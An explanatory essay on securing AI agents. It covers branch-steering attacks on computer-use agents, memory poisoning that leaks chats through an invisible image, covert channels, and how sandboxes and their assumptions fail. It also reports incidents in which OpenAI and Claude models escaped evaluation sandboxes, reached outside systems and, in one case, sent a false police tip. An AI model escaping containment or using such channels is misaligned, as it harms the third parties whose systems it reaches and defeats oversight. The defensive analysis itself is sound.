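Attackers responded to non-executable memory by chaining together pieces of code already in the program. Agents with fixed plans have a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planning model can't look at the screen, it has to write a plan with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice that needs closing. An attacker can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent will follow its own plan, click the notice and open the attacker's website.

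Labels help less here because a click has no fixed meaning. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting in advance what each branch may do and which destinations it may reach. In the paper's benchmark, this reduced the attacks' success rate to zero while the agent kept 97 percent of its usefulness.

Labels also have to outlast a single conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious website or document planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker by hiding them in the address of an invisible image. If an agent saves a note without its label, it can later mistake an attacker's text for its own memory. *SPA* (2026) therefore stores labels with the data that an agent carries from one request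 to the next.

### Learning from manuals and linked issues

The hardest tasks for these systems are those in which the agent is supposed to follow what it reads, such as paying a bill as described in a file or working through a list of jobs in an e-mail. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on data the agent has yet to read in 44 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43 percent of its Slack tasks, but in only 5 percent of its office tasks. In many of FIDES's banking failures, the agent read a file, which made the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocked the payment the user wanted.

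The same problem arises when the shop's agent reads the manual of a new deployment tool, or when an issue it has to summarise refers to another issue. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a useful new instruction differs from an attack in its source and in how much it changes the task. The agent may reasonably follow the manual's instructions on which option installs an update, but it shouldn't follow an instruction there to send the customer table to the tool's makers.

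They compare this to web browsers, which constantly load and run code from strangers. Browsers have several protections that could have counterparts for an agent:

| In a browser | For the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Content Security Policy: a site's owner lists where scripts may come from | the shop's owner lists whose manuals the agent may follow |
| Same-origin policy: a page from one site can't read another site's data | a tool's manual may affect only calls to that tool |
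| Sandboxed frames: embedded content runs in isolation | a sub-agent without access to customer data reads the linked issue |
| Subresource Integrity: a script must match the version the developer approved | the manual must match the version the owner approved |

The agent counterparts are harder to enforce. A browser can identify the address a script came from, but once several texts are in a prompt, nobody can reliably tell which of them prompted an action. A website's owner also chooses its scripts, whereas an agent's user often expects the agent to find the necessary instructions by itself. The rule in the second row would therefore work only if the agent read each manual in a separate conversation that could produce only calls to the tool it describes.

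CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the descriptions that come with tools are trustworthy, so their guarantees don't cover an attacker who can edit those descriptions.

### Who may remove a label

If labels could only accumulate, the agent would eventually be unable to do anything important. *Endorsement* changes a label from untrusted to trusted, and *declassification* changes a secret label to public or to one that allows more readers. Both are deliberate exceptions to the rules, so the guarantee depends on who can make them. Christodorescu and colleagues reserve policy decisions for an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer, and don't let outside content expand permissions. The agent's model shouldn't remove labels on its own either, because the text it has read may have manipulated it.

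In Prudentia, the model can request an endorsement but only the user can grant it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an e-mail with ten jobs, each requiring an important action. The user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions separately, but this would also endorse an eleventh job that an attacker had hidden in small print. The user therefore has to read the whole text that the agent will receive, and for long texts it may be safer to approve each action separately.

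Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation. A customer's address may go to the courier who delivers the bicycle, but that doesn't make it public, so the researchers prefer to ask about each transmission. FIDES can also apply a rule called robust declassification, which permits a release only if the decision came from a trusted conversation. The agent may send an address to the courier if the owner asks it to, but a stranger's e-mail can't trigger the same release.

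A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the text is harmless, because the signer may be dishonest or mistaken, may have lost control of the key, or may have copied a paragraph from someone else. A valid signature is therefore not enough reason to endorse text automatically, and neither is an official source. Niu and colleagues report that researchers have found more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw's add-ons.

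A signed message from the shop's supplier should carry the label "from the supplier" rather than "trusted". The owner can then decide what the supplier may influence. The agent might use the message to update wholesale prices, but it would still need the owner's approval to change the bank account that the shop pays.

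## Confining what a program can reach

Information-flow labels restrict data only on the paths that the labelling software covers. Isolation, a blunter method, limits which files, networks and services a program can reach, so it removes many of the paths an agent might misuse.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. A modern example is a tax calculator that needs a bicycle shop's accounts. The shop can withhold all its other data, but the calculator might still send the accounts to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a leak is harder to detect than a wrong result because it usually leaves the customer no evidence for a complaint.

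A *storage channel* is anything the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, such as a file. A *covert channel* is something nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the computer. The calculator could alternate between heavy computing and waiting, while a second program on the same machine measures its own speed and reads the pattern as ones and zeros. Lampson also counted legitimate outputs as channels. If the calculator's owner gets a copy of each bill, the amount can encode a few bits of the customer's data.

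Engineers now often call storage channels covert too. In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov uses "timing channel" for a channel that transmits information through when something happens rather than what happens.

Some storage channels are hard to recognise. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program with only read access can therefore signal a one by opening a file and a zero by leaving it closed, and its owner's program can detect which by trying to write to the file. The two programs use two more files to signal when each is ready for the next bit. Lampson's remedy was to give the reader a private copy of the file as soon as another program tries to write to it.

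The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because it would rule out even requests to the operating system. He proposed instead that the program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The customer must also determine everything that enters the legitimate and covert channels. For a bill, that means calculating the amount from a published price list. To control the load on the computer, the operating system may have to slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity. Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that systems can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels slows the systems unreasonably.

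Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how fast a covert channel can transmit. This protects large amounts of data better than small secrets. At one bit per second, a channel could carry a 256-bit secret key in just over four minutes, but would need more than 18 days to carry a table of 2,000 customer records of 100 bytes each.

Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory from one job to the next, but many agents keep notes between tasks. Most agents also send the whole conversation to a model on another company's servers, so by Lampson's rule the customer has to trust that company or confine it. An agent's sandbox must prevent harmful actions as well as data leaks, because the shop's owner has at least as much to fear from the database being deleted as from it being leaked.

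### From processes to separate machines

Forms of isolation differ mainly in what the program still shares with its neighbours:

| Isolation | What is separate | What neighbours share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | memory | the operating system's kernel, the user's files, the network, the hardware | almost none |
| Process with restricted directories | memory and a chosen set of folders | the kernel, the network, the hardware | little, though someone has to choose the folders |
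| Container | files, list of running programs, network settings | the kernel, the hardware | little memory, a start-up time of a second or less |
| Small virtual machine | all of the above and the kernel | the hypervisor, the hardware | more memory, a slightly longer start |
| Separate hardware | the whole computer | the network and any service that both machines use | one machine per program |

The kernel, the core of an operating system, has full control of the machine. All containers on a computer share one kernel, so a flaw in it can let a program in one container take over the others. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, though no single computer uses all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program that takes control of that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, which can be far smaller. Amazon's Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual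 machines, starts one in about an eighth of a second and uses about 5 megabytes of extra memory for each.

Virtual machines on one computer still share its processor. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let a program time its own operations to work out the contents of memory it had no right to read. Running programs on separate hardware prevents this, but a program can still reach other computers over the network.

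The ranking in the table does not reflect what the owner puts inside each environment. A virtual machine that contains the password to the shop's live database protects the shop's orders less well than an ordinary process without the password.

### What a sandbox assumes

A sandbox is only as good as three assumptions:

- The code and settings that enforce the boundary are correct.
- Shared services do nothing on the program's behalf beyond their purpose.
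- The confined program is no better at finding flaws than the people who tested the boundary.

Suppose several sandboxes share a backup service that can read every file in the company. If the service restores any file a caller names, a sandboxed program can get the payroll file without breaking out of its sandbox. The service is then a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it uses its own permissions on behalf of a program that lacks them.

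The third assumption substitutes for proof of the first two. Testers' failure to find a flaw is good evidence only if they search at least as well as the program will. This hardly matters for most software, such as a program that resizes photographs, because it never searches for flaws. But a capable agent may search thoroughly, in thousands of parallel runs, if escaping confinement would help with its task. That undermines the third assumption. It also puts the second in doubt, because engineers often build internal services for colleagues who have no wish to abuse them.

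### The incident of July 2026 and the repairs

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation got past their isolation controls and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Christodorescu and colleagues find that the protections fell short of three classical principles. Some requests reached the outside without a proper check, which violates complete mediation. Runs that should have been isolated could exchange information, contrary to secure information flow. Access meant for a narrow purpose let the agents reach much more, contrary to least privilege.

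OpenAI announced stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. It built new network controls so that compromising one program or service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. These extra barriers help only if the flaw that defeats one doesn't also defeat the next. OpenAI is also investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack the boundaries.

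OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it uses reinforcement learning to train a model with tools that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or evaluates such a model. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the training or evaluation unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The repairs slowed research. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that it was accepting stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in late August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

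*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. Claude had submitted forms on real websites, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In other cases that Anthropic reported, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Removing the connection is simpler than deciding which requests to allow, but evaluations of web tasks then have to use copies of websites, which may be less realistic.

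### The objection from capability

Some people conclude from such incidents that no barrier outside the model will hold a sufficiently capable one. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Any boundary large enough to be useful contains flaws that its builders don't know about.
2. More capable models find more of these flaws.
3. Some models will look for them, because a way out can help with an assigned task.
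4. One success is enough, and models get a very large number of tries.
5. So for any such boundary, some model will eventually get through.

Evidence supports each premise. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes most software as "riddled with bugs" that AI can now easily find and exploit. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which recent models were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations.

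On the third premise, OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these 198 contributed substantially to the incident. But in a later test, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

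The arithmetic behind the fourth premise is the same as for repeated tries against a fallible check. If each run independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one of 100,000 runs gets out is about 0.63.

Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the July failures were failures of implementation and don't show that containment is inherently ineffective. They say engineers have to apply its principles to the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect paths. In effect, this reply rejects the first premise. Skill helps a model find flaws that exist, but it can't defeat a boundary without flaws, just as no player can beat a correct strategy at noughts and crosses. Christodorescu and colleagues add that explicit rules can be tightened without permitting anything they used to block, as long as enforcement stays correct, whereas retraining a model to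 remove one bad behaviour may bring back another.

This reply is weak because engineers can blame any escape on faulty implementation after the event. If they always do, no escape could count as evidence against their view. Christodorescu and colleagues also concede that correct implementation is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. The two sides may therefore make similar predictions about the boundaries that most companies have today.

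### Evidence that would settle it

The disagreement is partly empirical, because it depends on how models escape. An escape through a wrong setting supports the reply, while an escape through a boundary that experts had configured correctly and had tried and failed to break supports the objection.

Anthropic's known cases mostly support the reply. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three occasions on which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break through a barrier. Anthropic's *Improving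 our alignment and security efforts* reports that monitors found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software, though models exploited wrong settings inside it.

Such a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

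The OpenAI case is more mixed. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, so the models found something that the testers hadn't, as the objection predicts. But people also missed chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors of written reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems.

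A better test would be to have successive generations of models attack one small, carefully configured boundary, and to repair every flaw they find. If the attacks stop succeeding, even when the next generation tries, the earlier failures lay in the implementation. If every generation keeps finding new ways through, the objection is right about that kind of boundary, even if the principles imply otherwise. OpenAI's continuous tests could supply such data if the company published the results.

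### What a proof about the boundary covers

Engineers can also try to make the first premise false by proving that a boundary has no flaws of a certain kind. A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, provided that the real machine behaves like the proof's mathematical model.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel small enough for people to verify, which can keep programs apart in the way Anderson's reference monitor requires. The original version had about 8,700 lines of C code, and Anthropic estimates that verifying it took 20 person-years, or about two lines per person per working day. The original proof showed that the C code does what its specification says, but it assumed that the processor, the compiler, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written machine code were correct. Later proofs removed the need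 to trust the compiler on some processors and covered the flow of information between programs, but they did not cover timing channels.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it enormous numbers of generated inputs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' total length in its title. Nobody could read that much, but a small program checks every step, so it doesn't matter that an untrusted model wrote the proofs. Sha's system could use an unverified sorting program in the same way.

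EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 test programs that call the libraries. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Testing could never cover that many inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

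This matters for sandboxes because software outside the boundary often has to read files that the confined program wrote, and memory errors in such software are a classic way out. But the proofs leave a good deal open:

- **Correct results.** An image library that always returned a blank picture would pass, because it wouldn't crash.
- **Other uses.** A program may call the library in a way that none of the 239 test programs does.
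- **Other machines.** The proofs assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common in servers than x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof that covers a whole Linux process on x86, which the two companies believe to be the first of its kind.
- **Software underneath.** jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a test that ran a verified program 105 million times. The program's own code had no memory errors. The test did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting software on which the program depends.

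Unless its specification defines who may have which file, a backup service with a perfect proof of this kind would still give the payroll to anyone who asked. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In their example, an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. This produced 16 proposed bug fixes but didn't establish that the code was correct.

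Proofs that are easy to produce still weaken the objection from capability, because the same skill that helps a model find a flaw can help another prove that a component has none. They help most with small components that have a clear specification. A proof that covers an entire cloud service, including its settings and everyone who may change them, is much further off.

### How coding agents are sandboxed

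Coding agents on a user's own computer mostly rely on lighter forms of isolation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the operating-system sandbox in Claude Code as optional. When it is on, shell commands can normally change files only in the project's folder, and their network traffic must go through a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses. OpenAI's Codex also limits changes to the project's folder and by default gives commands no network access. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer versions that run each task in an isolated environment on the company's servers.

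An agent needs limits on both network and file access. If its network access were unrestricted, it could read a secret key and send it out. Limiting only the network would not be enough, because the agent could edit a program that later runs outside the sandbox and so regain network access.

The limits also hinder ordinary work. An agent with no network access can't install a missing library, look up current documentation or test its code against a real service. Tools that create containers may not run inside the sandbox. OpenAI's illustrative figures for Codex show the sandbox interfering with about 7 percent of the agent's actions. Each exception to the limits restores some usefulness but opens a path that someone has to check. But Anthropic found that a sandbox spares the user most permission requests.

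Sandboxing suits programming because the product is a set of files, which a person or program can inspect before they leave the sandbox. The bicycle shop's agent is harder to confine because its job is to change live servers. The owner could let it work in a virtual machine with a copy of the shop's software and invented customers, and have a small program outside apply each approved change to the live servers. This would work well for a database migration but badly for a retry storm, which depends on requests from real customers, so the agent would also need permission to read measurements from the live servers.
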